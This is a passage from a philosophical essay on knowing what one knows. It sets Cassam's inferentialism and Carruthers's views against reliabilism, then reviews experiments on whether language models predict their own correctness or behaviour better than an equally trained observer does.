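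Cassam first answers that Katherine starts from feelings and images, which aren't beliefs. But she still has to know what she is feeling. In the book's next chapter, *Knowing Your Evidence*, he considers the reply that she simply notices it. That would stop the regress, but he doubts that a yearning for another child has a distinctive feel. People can yearn for many things, and Katherine recognises this yearning partly because she knows what has been on her mind. Similarly, if she says to herself "I want another one" as she folds her son's clothes, she understands the words because of what she has been thinking about. Since this background knowledge helps to justify her interpretation, Cassam concludes that she infers her feelings too.

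The *Review* gives two opposing examples. Katherine might suddenly yearn for a cup of tea while thinking about babies, and she wouldn't mistake this for wanting a child. If her husband has been pressing her to have one, the same background would also fit a yearning for him to stop, yet she might easily tell which yearning she has. This shows that background knowledge alone isn't enough for her to identify a yearning, but Cassam says that she combines it with how the yearning feels.

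If feelings have to be inferred too, the regress seems to return. Cassam answers that explaining one piece of knowledge always means taking some other knowledge for granted. Katherine knows what has been on her mind because she remembers it. He admits that her interpretations may eventually depend on one another, but compares them to simultaneous equations, in which each unknown helps determine the others. The circle would be vicious only if she already had to know that she was yearning for a child in order to find out that she was.

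A reliabilist can reply more briefly by rejecting the internalist requirement that starts the regress. Even Cassam argues only that people have to know their evidence when they consciously draw a conclusion from it. Koriat's students didn't consciously infer that they knew a string when they felt that they knew it, and on Goldman's theory they didn't need to.

### Where Cassam and Carruthers differ

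Winokur (2022) groups Cassam with Carruthers as a sceptic about whether knowledge of one's own attitudes is especially secure and has its own source. Cassam borrows from Carruthers the idea that people must interpret their feelings and inner speech. But Carruthers mainly wants to explain how people know their current thoughts, and he thinks it uncontroversial that they learn their standing attitudes from these. Cassam disagrees, because people can also infer an attitude from behaviour. Cassam's inferentialism also doesn't require a single mindreading faculty that uses only sensory evidence. If psychologists found separate faculties for oneself and for others, Carruthers's ISA theory would be false, but Cassam could still be right about what justifies people's beliefs about themselves.

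Carruthers (2015), reviewing *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, agrees with Cassam that people know their attitudes from evidence. He mainly objects that Cassam considers only evidence about the particular person, such as her past behaviour and mental images. People can also learn a great deal about themselves from what psychologists have discovered about humans in general.

### From wanting to knowing

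Cassam's chapters are about attitudes such as beliefs and desires, and he doesn't take the further steps needed to apply them to second-order knowledge. To know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the contestant must believe it, and inferentialism offers an account of how she knows that she does. But her belief must also be true and well founded, and evidence that she holds it needn't be evidence that it is either. Katherine's envy and daydreams bear on what she wants, which is all she is asking about, whereas whether the contestant knows the capital also depends on which city it is and where she learned the answer.

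The argument by elimination arguably works better for second-order knowledge than for belief. Boghossian needed a disputed theory of thought to cast doubt on inner observation, but here it is enough that looking inward won't reveal a misprint in an atlas. The contestant also doesn't seem to know on the basis of nothing that she knows an answer, given how easily people are wrong about this, so inference is the remaining option. It still might not be inference from evidence, because Byrne's rule KNOW goes directly from the answer to "I know it".

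If she needs a linking assumption, though, the one for KNOW would be "I know what I conclude", which is weak because it is false of her wrong and lucky answers. She would do better to assume "I know the answers that come to me quickly and feel familiar". Das and Salow would deny that she needs any such assumption. But Cassam's complaint about BEL also applies to KNOW, because the fact that Canberra is the capital gives her no obvious reason to think that she knows it.

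Extended in this way, inferentialism requires more of the contestant than Goldman does. She must be justified in believing that she usually knows the answers that come quickly and feel familiar, even if she has never put this into words. Years of having her answers marked could justify this belief, but someone whose answers had never been checked might lack that justification, however reliable her cues were. Second-order knowledge would then resemble Ernest Sosa's reflective knowledge, which requires some grasp of why one's source can be trusted.

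Her evidence also gives her less of an advantage over other people than Katherine's gives Katherine. Melissa can learn about Katherine's daydreams only from Katherine. But a librarian who has heard about the misprint may be better able than the contestant to say whether the contestant knows the answer she took from that atlas. Both of them can also acquire the general knowledge that Carruthers recommends. If the contestant reads about Koriat's deceptive questions, she learns that feeling sure of an answer sometimes means very little, and the librarian can learn this about her from the same article.

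## Do people and language models predict themselves better than an observer does?

The contestant and the librarian could both read about deceptive questions, but one of them might still be better at judging the contestant's answers. In the quiz example, her friend matched her only because that was stipulated. To test whether real subjects predict themselves better than observers do, experimenters give both the same questions and the same record of the subject's past answers, then compare how well each predicts which new answers will be right.

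A simple comparison can mislead. If the friend teaches geography, he may do better than she does just because he can spot her wrong answers. If he knows no geography, she may do better just because she can tell which questions are hard. One remedy is to take two subjects, A and B, and have each predict both themselves and the other. Write "A on B" for A's score at predicting B. Then:

self-advantage = ½ × [(A on A + B on B) − (A on B + B on A)]

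If A is better at predicting everyone, one score in each bracket rises and the two increases cancel out. This leaves the benefit specific to predicting oneself.

### People and their observers

Koriat's letter experiment comes close to such a test. An observer who knew only how many letters each student reported could have matched the students' own predictions. But only the students could have said which letters came to mind, so the observer would have depended on them for those counts.

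The observer may also need practice in interpreting the cues. In Koriat and Ackerman's experiment, learners and observers could use the same study times as a cue but interpreted them in opposite ways, so the learners may have done better only because they knew what the times indicated.

Given these results, we should be cautious about assuming, as some machine-learning papers do, that people can look inside themselves and language models can't. People certainly have feelings that nobody else has, but those feelings may not improve their predictions about themselves.

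### Early tests on language models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models give fairly well-calibrated probabilities when asked whether their own answers are right. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would know the answer. Good calibration doesn't show that a model predicts its own accuracy better than an observer does, because the observer's predictions might be equally well calibrated.

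In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained two language models on a record of the first model's behaviour, then had both predict what the first would do in new hypothetical situations. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, but this advantage appeared mainly on simple tasks and didn't reliably extend to unfamiliar ones.

The model may have succeeded by working out what it would say and then describing that. For example, if asked whether its answer would begin with a vowel, it could produce the answer internally and check the first letter. This resembles the transparency method. But to predict whether its answer is *correct*, a model needs more than the answer, just as the contestant needs more than "Canberra" to judge whether that answer is correct.

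*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that some later studies suggest language models can monitor themselves, while others conclude that the models' confidence judgements are still poor.

### Two models predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of whether language models can predict if their own answers are correct. Two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Another model, which had the correct answers, graded their responses.

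The researchers then trained copies of each model on about 10,000 marked questions, some to predict Llama's results and others to predict Qwen's, and tested them on about 3,500 new questions. In one version, a copy saw only the question and predicted whether the answer would be correct. In the other, it also saw the answer and judged whether it was correct. Each copy responded "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence.

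The table gives two scores. Accuracy is the percentage of verdicts that were right. AUROC is the chance that a predictor is more confident about a randomly chosen correct answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one, so .5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Koriat used a closely related statistic, gamma. If there are no ties, a gamma of .5 corresponds to an AUROC of .75.

| Predictor and subject | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
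|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on Llama | 77.6% | .747 | 80.7% | .788 |
| Qwen on Llama | 78.2% | .753 | 84.4% | .875 |
| Qwen on Qwen | 83.1% | .763 | 84.6% | .838 |
| Llama on Qwen | 82.8% | .732 | 84.4% | .784 |

Xiao and colleagues highlight the 77.6% and 78.2% in the first column. These figures show how accurately the two models predicted, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama was no better at this than Qwen. But Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about as well as either model. The same is true of predictions about Qwen, which got 83.5% right.

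The AUROC scores are more informative because a predictor that gave every question the same confidence would score only .5. They show that both models had learned something about which questions were hard. Again, Llama did no better than Qwen at predicting Llama.

With the answers hidden, the self-advantage formula gives −0.15 percentage points for accuracy and about +.013 for AUROC. The researchers also report AUROC for two pairs of smaller models in this version of the test, and the formula gives +.005 and +.009 for those. Differences this small may be noise, but all three AUROC differences are positive, so the results can't rule out a slight advantage for self-prediction.

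When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which would help it recognise a wrong answer. The self-advantage was negative in this condition, at −1.75 points for accuracy and about −.017 for AUROC. This is plausibly because the gap in training that led a model to a wrong answer also prevents it from noticing the mistake, while a model with different gaps may notice it.

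Training might have removed some ability the models had before. To check this, the researchers had five smaller models predict themselves and one another without that training. The strongest of the five, Qwen3-8B, was the best predictor of every model. Its AUROC scores ranged from .79 to .84, and the lowest was for predicting itself.

### What the observer learns from

If predictors don't rely on privileged access, they must use something an observer can also get. To find out what, Xiao and colleagues trained predictors for a smaller model, Llama3.1-8B, with different amounts of information. A predictor that saw only the question was right 70.4% of the time. This rose to 74.5% when it also saw which option the model had chosen, and to 79.2% with the full written answer. So the wording of an answer helps too. For example, "I believe the answer is 4" may be less likely to be right than a plain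 "4".

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, including its own, using the same number of training steps per model as before. It then predicted its own correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's results, with an AUROC of .867 against .835. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a predictor can learn which ones from any model's results.

This general predictor also did well on a practical test that resembles the contestant's decision about when to say "I know". The researchers used it to pick out answers by Llama3-70B that were likely to be right, while allowing an error rate of 5%, which is roughly the contestant's error rate when she said "I know". They report that they could accept 30.0% more answers with it than with Llama's own untrained confidence. However, the predictor judged only whether answers were correct.

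The predictor was less reliable with unfamiliar questions. After training on MMLU, it could still tell right answers from wrong ones on a trivia test, but its confidence was off by about 10 percentage points on average. A predictor trained on that trivia test was off by about 2 points. Even a good observer may therefore need to know how often the subject succeeds on a particular kind of question.

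### How agreement can hide private information

The results from Xiao and colleagues fit two explanations. Models may have no private information about whether they will be right. Or they may have some, but the observer model may predict their success equally well from private information about whether it would be right itself, because the two models usually succeed on the same questions.

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions, with these results:

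| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 500 | 100 |
| A is wrong | 100 | 300 |

Suppose A and B are both right or both wrong in 800 of 1,000 cases, and B can tell perfectly when B itself will be right but has no separate information about A. If B predicts that A will succeed exactly when B would, B's predictions will be correct 800 times. If A has a private signal about itself that is correct 80% of the time, A's predictions about itself will also be correct 800 times. Their scores are equal even though A has information about itself that B lacks.

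The difference appears in the 200 cases where the models disagree. B's predictions about A are wrong in all of them. If A's signal is as good there as elsewhere, A is right in 160 of them.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this idea to look for private information. At the end of each question, before the model answered, they recorded its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer correctly, without asking the model anything about itself.

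For each model, one classifier used the model's own hidden states, and others used the hidden states of different models reading the same question. The main test covered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The researchers also used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but doesn't answer questions.

Across all the questions, a model's own hidden states generally predicted it no better than another model's did. Gemma's own hidden states did predict it better on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models. For mathematics, even the embedding model's hidden states did as well as the model's own.

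The models agreed, in the same sense as A and B, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. When the researchers looked only at the questions where the models disagreed, each model's own hidden states predicted its success on facts better than any other model's did. This advantage appeared for all three models and all three sets of factual questions, but there was still none for mathematics.

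### How large the advantage is

The advantage on facts was about 5%, but this doesn't mean that the classifiers were right 5 percentage points more often. It is the share of the distance to a perfect AUROC that was closed by using the model's own hidden states:

share closed = (own score − best outside score) ÷ (1 − best outside score)

In a version of the test that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's own hidden states beat the best outside source by .034 on disagreements in the TriviaQA set, closing 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. That distance must have been about .50 (.034/.068), so the outside source scored about .50 and Gemma's own hidden states about .53. On all the TriviaQA questions, Gemma's own score works out at about .75.

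The same calculation for the three original models gives own scores between roughly .50 and .57 on factual disagreements. Some of these are hardly better than guessing. The advantage was also statistically reliable in only seven of the nine comparisons once the larger model was included. (These are averages over many layers of the models, and the best single layers showed larger advantages.)

Testing only on disagreements also creates a problem. In the example of A and B, the 200 disagreements are exactly the cases where B's information about itself is misleading about A. A classifier that used A's hidden states but guessed at random would be right in about 100 of these cases and would easily beat one that used B's. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the outside classifier being misled, rather than from the model's own classifier doing well.

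Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that disagreements are harder to predict. They reply that this should have hurt both kinds of classifier equally, whereas the outside classifiers' performance fell more. But it would also have fallen more if those classifiers had been relying on A's chances of success to predict B's. Even then, the results would suggest that models have some private information, since B's hidden states would contain information about B that A's lacked. But the size of the advantage would be a poor measure of how much the model's own hidden states add.

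### Why facts differ from mathematics

The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if the private information is about memory. Two models may have learned different facts in training, so one can't always tell whether the other has learned who wrote a particular novel. But a long calculation is likely to be hard for any model of similar ability, and an observer can see that from the problem.

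Ashuach and colleagues found some support for this by testing layers separately. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the advantage on facts was near zero in the early ones. It became consistently positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through, roughly where earlier work suggests that models retrieve facts, and then grew. Mathematics showed no such pattern, and on one of the two sets the outside classifiers did better in most layers.

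But much of the information wasn't about the particular fact. The researchers reduced the questions to names and nouns, and trained classifiers on the resulting hidden states. For factual questions, the classifiers kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing.

This is similar to Reder's finding that familiar words in a question make people feel that they know the answer. An observer can see that a question is about a famous person and guess that the model has learned a lot about him, but it is harder for the observer to tell whether the model has learned his date of birth.

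### Predicting what would change an answer

Models might still have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour, even if they have little in predicting whether they will be right. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with odd behaviour that the researchers found in ordinary conversations. For instance, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B said that a piece of computer code produced whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. After the researchers changed the labels "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

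They turned many cases like this into yes-or-no questions about whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer such questions about themselves and about each other. If Qwen had useful private information about itself, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than a copy of Llama trained on the same examples. It didn't, and neither did Llama when the roles were reversed.

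The researchers mainly tested behaviour with a clear cause, and left out cases where small wording changes had effects nobody could readily explain. This could have removed some cases where private information would help, but they say their main conclusions also held without this selection.

A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, also learned to predict itself. It did so about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 predicted it from the conversation alone, without training on Qwen's behaviour. This doesn't show whether Qwen had an advantage over an equally informed observer, because no other model received the same training.

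Other work from 2026 supports the null result. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports no consistent advantage when models learn to explain their own behaviour rather than another model's, and finds that general ability matters at least as much. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted the models' behaviour better than they did themselves when both used the same record of past behaviour. Its predictions had an average correlation of .28 with what the models did, against .19 for the models' own predictions, though neither correlation is high.

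### When the input gives the answer away

An observer doesn't have to be another language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether apparent self-reports could come from the words in the input. They re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Ji-An and colleagues gave each sentence one of two labels according to the pattern it produced in the model's hidden states. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own internal states.

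Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's initial representation of the words, before it had processed them in context. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The model could therefore have learned which sentences got which label without using any later internal state.

Another version of the experiment used labels that no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The labels still depended on the model's hidden states, so a model that could read those states might have predicted them. But the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have been if it had always chosen the more common label.

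They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues about conflicting information. A model might have learned that Paris is the capital of France and then read a text claiming that it is Rome. The experimenters measured how strongly the model's internal states favoured each city, sorted the results into three groups, and had the model predict the group from examples. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time about the strength of the true answer and 54% about the strength of the false one. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%.

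Similarly, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model judged its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its text is, no better than another model did from the same text.

### Detecting a change inside the model

An experiment can avoid the problem of informative inputs by changing a model's internal activity without changing the text it reads. In work by Jack Lindsey, researchers added a concept to a model's internal activity this way and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude models sometimes reported one correctly and rarely reported one when nothing had been added. An observer with only the prompt could not have told the two cases apart.

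Singh and colleagues accept that success here depends on something internal, but question what the model detects. They added a third case, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a particular concept but did not alter its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had given results like Claude's on the original test, often reported an injected thought in this case too.

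When the models had three possible answers (a change to the prompt, a change to their internal activity, or no change), they still couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual. A private signal can be real and still be a poor guide to its cause. For example, a person who feels dizzy has a cue that others lack, but she may not be able to tell whether she is ill or has just stood up too quickly.

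### Information that a model may not use

Ashuach and colleagues used classifiers to extract private information from the models' hidden states. This doesn't show that a model uses the information when it says how confident it is. Similarly, a brain scan might show that someone is about to forget a name before she feels that she will.

Training can make a model's confidence a better guide to whether its answers are correct. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Llama3-70B's confidence in its own answers had an AUROC of .584 before training and .788 after training on its own record. Training may have taught it to use information it already had, or it may have just learned from the record which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. Qwen reached .875 when trained on the same record, so the improvement is not evidence that Llama3-70B had private information.

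A better test would change the internal signal and see whether the model's stated confidence changed with it. Ashuach and colleagues propose altering the signal to see whether the model's answers become more or less accurate. That would show whether the signal affects the answers, but it could do so without affecting the model's judgements about them, so the experimenters would have to measure both accuracy and stated confidence.

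Most of the models in these experiments are also small or fairly old. In Ashuach and colleagues' study, Qwen-3-32B showed much the same pattern as the smaller models, but it is far smaller than the 397-billion-parameter Qwen that Karvonen and colleagues trained. None of the comparisons by Xiao, Ashuach or Karvonen and their colleagues tested whether a leading commercial model of 2026 predicts itself better than an equally trained observer does.

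Such a test would need at least two models of similar strength, each trained on the other's record as well as its own. If the strongest model available predicted itself better than a weaker observer did, that might only show that it was better at recognising hard questions. The test would also need enough factual questions on which the two models disagreed, and leading models that both answer nearly everything correctly would rarely disagree.

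## Does it matter that an observer could make the same prediction?

Suppose a leading model and an equally trained observer turned out to be equally good at predicting which of the model's answers were correct. It would take a further argument to show that the model didn't know what it knew. A philosopher who insists on a first-person method could offer this one, the argument from replication:

1. Knowing that one knows something takes a first-person method.
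2. A method that an observer could use is not a first-person method.
3. A language model predicts its own correctness by a method that an observer could use.
4. So a language model doesn't know that it knows, even when its self-predictions are true.

Reliabilists deny premise 1, because they care how reliable a method is and not who else can use it. Carruthers and Cassam also deny it, since they think people know their own attitudes from evidence. Das and Salow could deny premise 3 for any model that follows KNOW, the rule that leads from "p" to "I know that p". An observer who applied that rule to the model would credit the model with knowing everything the observer knew. Premise 3 is also doubtful if models use the private information about factual questions that Ashuach and colleagues found in the models' hidden states.

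Premise 1 gets much of its appeal from cases of belief. In an example from *Looking Without to See Within* (Blog of the APA, 2025), someone says she thinks there is beer in the fridge. One might ask why she thinks so, but it would be almost pedantic to ask how she knows that she thinks so. If she says she *knows* there is beer, however, it is reasonable to ask how she knows that she knows. She might answer that she put it there an hour ago, and her flatmate could give the same answer on her behalf.

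The argument also applies to people. The contestant's friend in the audience used the same cues to judge her answers and reached the same verdicts as she did. If such agreement shows that a model doesn't know that it knows, it shows the same about the contestant, unless she has some other way of telling what she knows.

### Cues, method and accuracy

An observer who "could make the same prediction" might share the subject's cues, her method of judging from them, or her accuracy. Koriat and Ackerman's learners and watchers shared a cue but not a method. A friend listening over a bad phone line might share the contestant's method of judging by speed but not her cue, and go wrong because the line adds pauses. The official with the answer card shared neither her cue nor her method, but his accuracy was close to hers. He was right 94% of the time when he said "She knows this one", compared with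 her 95%.

Experiments on language models mostly compare accuracy, while premise 3 is about method. Two predictors can use different methods and be equally accurate. They can also use the same method and differ in accuracy just because one has had more practice.

For a reliabilist, none of these comparisons matters in itself. Suppose the friend starts the evening as a poor judge of the contestant and gradually comes to judge her as well as she judges herself. She doesn't lose her second-order knowledge as he improves.

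### Copying a mind

The argument depends on what "could use" means in premises 2 and 3. A program and all its internal states can be copied onto another computer, so an observer with a copy of a model can run whatever process the model uses to judge whether it knows an answer, and get the same result. If a method doesn't count as first-person when an observer could in principle replicate it, then no program could have a first-person method, even if it had a perfect monitor of its own memory. Experiments on self-prediction would then be irrelevant, because no finding could change that conclusion.

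People would face the same problem if someone learned to duplicate brains, because a person's duplicate could make the same prediction about her that she makes about herself. But it would be very strange if the contestant stopped knowing what she knew because someone had made a duplicate of her.

A defender of first-person methods can reply that the duplicate isn't using the method on the contestant. When the duplicate thinks "Canberra is the capital, so I know that it is", she reaches a conclusion about herself. To learn about the contestant, she must also assume that the contestant is just like her. This reply seems right for KNOW, but it doesn't help someone who judges by cues. The contestant reasons from "The answer came to me at once" to "I know it", and her friend can reason from "The answer came to her at once" to "She knows it" without assuming that he resembles her.

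So the possibility of copying isn't enough to support premise 3. The premise needs either a claim about how the model reaches its verdicts or a more limited idea of what an observer can do.

### Two definitions of introspection

Researchers who ask whether language models can introspect have faced the same problem. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This definition, which they call lightweight, doesn't mention observers. They compare it with theories on which people understand themselves by applying their theory of other minds to their own behaviour.

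*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too permissive. If someone takes a feverish woman's temperature while she sleeps and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can correctly report that she has a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused her report, but she hasn't introspected.

Under their own definition, a model introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party "without special knowledge of the situation". The process needn't be perfectly reliable.

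Suppose a model can predict in a single step whether it will answer a question correctly, and its predictions are right 80% of the time. An observer can also reach 80%, but only by asking the model each question twenty times and checking how often its answers agree. The model introspects if no observer can do as well with less computation than that, but not if an observer can reach 80% just by glancing at the question. Only the amount of computation counts, so faster chips wouldn't help the observer.

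The limit on computation doesn't by itself exclude a perfect copy of the model, because the copy does exactly the same computation as the original. To exclude it, Song and colleagues would have to count having the model's exact internal state as "special knowledge of the situation". *In-Context Neurofeedback* avoids the problem with a stricter definition that limits what the observer sees. Under this definition, a model has strict privileged access to something if its internal states encode it and the model can access it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it.

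### Guessing one's own temperature

The two sides disagree about a case in which a model works out its own temperature. To produce text, a model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If one word scores one point higher than another, it is e^(1/T) times as likely to come next, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the higher-scoring word is about 7.4 times as likely. At 1.5, it is about 1.9 times as likely, so the text is more surprising.

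When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains "for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high.

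Comșa and Shanahan count these reports as introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the style led to the report. But they reject a later Gemini model's claim that it read a poem aloud several times while composing it, which they consider mimicry of what human writers say.

They chose the temperature examples to illustrate their definition and didn't measure how often the model was right. Song and colleagues measured this with four other models, because the original ones were no longer available to them. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature was.

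In a second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at a temperature of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. Each model judged the temperature of its own sentences and of the other models' sentences. The models were no more accurate on their own sentences than on one another's, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

These results count against introspection on Song and colleagues' definition. They also count against knowledge on a reliabilist view, but there the reason is that the models' reports were unreliable, and they would have been just as unreliable without an observer.

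### Knowing without introspecting

The woman with the thermometer didn't introspect, but she surely knows that she has a fever, from evidence that anyone in the room can read. A better model might likewise be able to tell its temperature from its own sentences 99% of the time. If other models could infer it from those sentences equally well, the first model wouldn't be introspecting in Song and colleagues' sense, but a reliabilist could still say that it knew its temperature.

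A model could also introspect without knowing. If its predictions of its own success were right 55% of the time and no observer with the same resources could beat 50%, it would have an advantage over observers, but its predictions would be far too unreliable to count as knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues found private information of roughly this quality on the factual questions where models disagreed.

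The causal definition is no better as a test for knowledge. Suppose a model at a high temperature writes a crazy sentence because the user asked for one, then reports that its temperature is high. The report is true, and the temperature may have contributed to the wording. But the model would have made the same report at a low temperature, so its belief is neither sensitive nor safe. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes a related complaint, that it is easy to think of deviant causal processes that shouldn't count.

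Neither paper claims to define knowledge. Song and colleagues want to know when asking a model about itself would be more useful than having someone else examine it. The comparison with observers is essential for that purpose, but it would be a poor condition on knowledge. If somebody invented a way to predict a model's mistakes with little computation, the model could stop counting as introspective without changing at all, and it would be odd to say that it had also lost its knowledge of itself.

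### A model trained on its own record

We can apply the philosophical accounts to a hypothetical model that its developers have trained on 10,000 of its own answers, each marked right or wrong, much as Xiao and colleagues trained Llama. On 100 new questions it does as well as the contestant, with 72 true verdicts out of 76. A different model with the same training gives the same verdicts about the first model.

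This assumes that language models have beliefs and knowledge, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls highly controversial even for the most advanced models. It also assumes that "I know this" expresses a belief about knowledge. The marks showed only whether each answer was right, so the model may have learned to produce those words whenever an answer was likely to be right.

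Singh and colleagues explain why accurate reports can't settle this. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the model gets too large. The rule might be very accurate, but it wouldn't represent the model's internal states. They think introspection in the strong sense requires both that representation and privileged access.

Second-order knowledge also requires some understanding of what knowing is, because a signal that tracks correctness isn't yet a belief that one knows. One could test the trained model by telling it that its correct answer came from a garbled rhyme. If it understands what knowing is, it should accept that the answer was right but withdraw its claim to have known it.

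If the model passes, a reliabilist can say its true verdicts are second-order knowledge. The marks came from an answer key, so the training wasn't bootstrapping. The model also differs from the clairvoyant, whose hunches nobody had checked. But its success rate has to hold for the questions it is now asked, and Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor's confidence became less accurate on an unfamiliar test. It also needs cues that bear on the particular answer. If it has learned only that it is good at geography, it is in the same position as the contestant who reasons from her overall record.

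Binder, Chua and colleagues, in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, define introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and is neither contained in the training data nor derived from it. This definition would exclude much of what this model has learned. But a person who has learned from years of school marks that she confuses capitals with larger cities does know something about herself, even though her knowledge comes from a record that her teachers also have.

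### Interpretation, evidence and KNOW

On Carruthers' ISA theory, the model would need some equivalent of sensory evidence. For a language model, the closest equivalent to hearing its own inner speech is probably rereading the text it has already produced as it continues. The model could interpret "The capital is Canberra" as a confident answer and "I believe it may be Canberra" as a hesitant one. If it reasons in writing before it answers, it can also use how long the reasoning took as evidence.

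Carruthers's ISA theory fits less well if training has given the model a direct route from its hidden states to its verdicts, which would be more like the inner sense he denies people have. He could allow that a machine has one, because ISA is a theory about human minds. Whether the model uses a direct route or infers from cues, a reliable process could give it knowledge of what it knows, since reliability was the standard Carruthers used for people.

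The experiments by Singh and colleagues don't count against the interpretive route, because the researchers are criticizing a different claim, that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. They mention Carruthers' theory and Byrne's transparency theory as different views of self-knowledge, and say that the inferential view is easier to satisfy. Their experiments also show that the words in the input reveal a lot about a model's internal state, so the model had good evidence to infer from.

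Cassam's inferentialism also requires the model to have access to evidence that it knows the answer, and to be justified in assuming that the evidence supports that conclusion. The model has access to the question and its own answer. But it probably can't recall most of the 10,000 marked answers used to adjust it during training, just as an adult can't recall most of her school tests. Cassam lets people rely on assumptions they have never stated, so the model's implicit theory might be something like "Short, plain answers to questions like this are usually right." It is hard to say whether the training *justifies* that assumption or merely causes the model to behave as if it were true. The case would be clearer if the developers put the marked answers in the model's prompt, where it could cite them as evidence.

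A transparency theorist would ask whether the model follows KNOW, that is, whether it bases its verdict directly on its knowledge of the answer. The trained model doesn't seem to do this. It withholds "I know this" from 24 of its answers, so its verdict depends on more than the answer. Before the training, it might have said "I know this" about all 100 answers and followed KNOW in the 80 cases where it knew. The training made the model better at telling what it knows, but it may also have removed the only method here that an observer couldn't use.

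Gertler's worry that considering a question may create a new belief is also more pressing for models. At a high enough temperature, a model may answer the same question with "Canberra" the first time and "Sydney" the second. If it works out what it knows by answering again, it may learn about an answer it has just produced.

### Who is "I"?

Even if a model makes good predictions, they may not be about *itself*. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that current models have no persisting subject to introspect. She draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, and that different data centres may handle different steps. The steps are connected by a written record of the conversation, which the model rereads each time. Zakharova compares this with a fictional character's diary, which may sound introspective even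 though the character doesn't exist and so can't introspect.

Zakharova considers whether a looser kind of continuity would be enough. Derek Parfit held that a person persists through the right kind of causal connections between psychological states, such as memories and lasting beliefs, even if there is no separate self. Zakharova agrees with Birch that a stored transcript doesn't provide these connections.

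Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this objection. They accept that any model could take over another's conversation and act as if it had been there all along. To limit the problem, they had the model write its sentence and judge its temperature in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. The same reply could apply to second-order knowledge, since a model can answer a question and say whether it knows the answer in the same response. The facts it has learned also stay in the trained model between conversations and don't depend on the transcript. If there is still no subject that could know that it knows, it is hard to see what could know the capital of Australia. So the objection threatens both the assumption that models know things and the idea that they can infer what they know.

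Zakharova's second objection allows that there may be a subject, at least for a moment. When someone feels hungry, it makes no sense for her to think "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, and Shoemaker treated it as a mark of introspection. A model that judges its temperature from a piece of text lacks this immunity, because another model could have written the text. Zakharova compares the model to a person who rereads her own muddled paragraph about elephants and decides that the writer must have been anxious, using the same reasoning she would use if someone else had written it.

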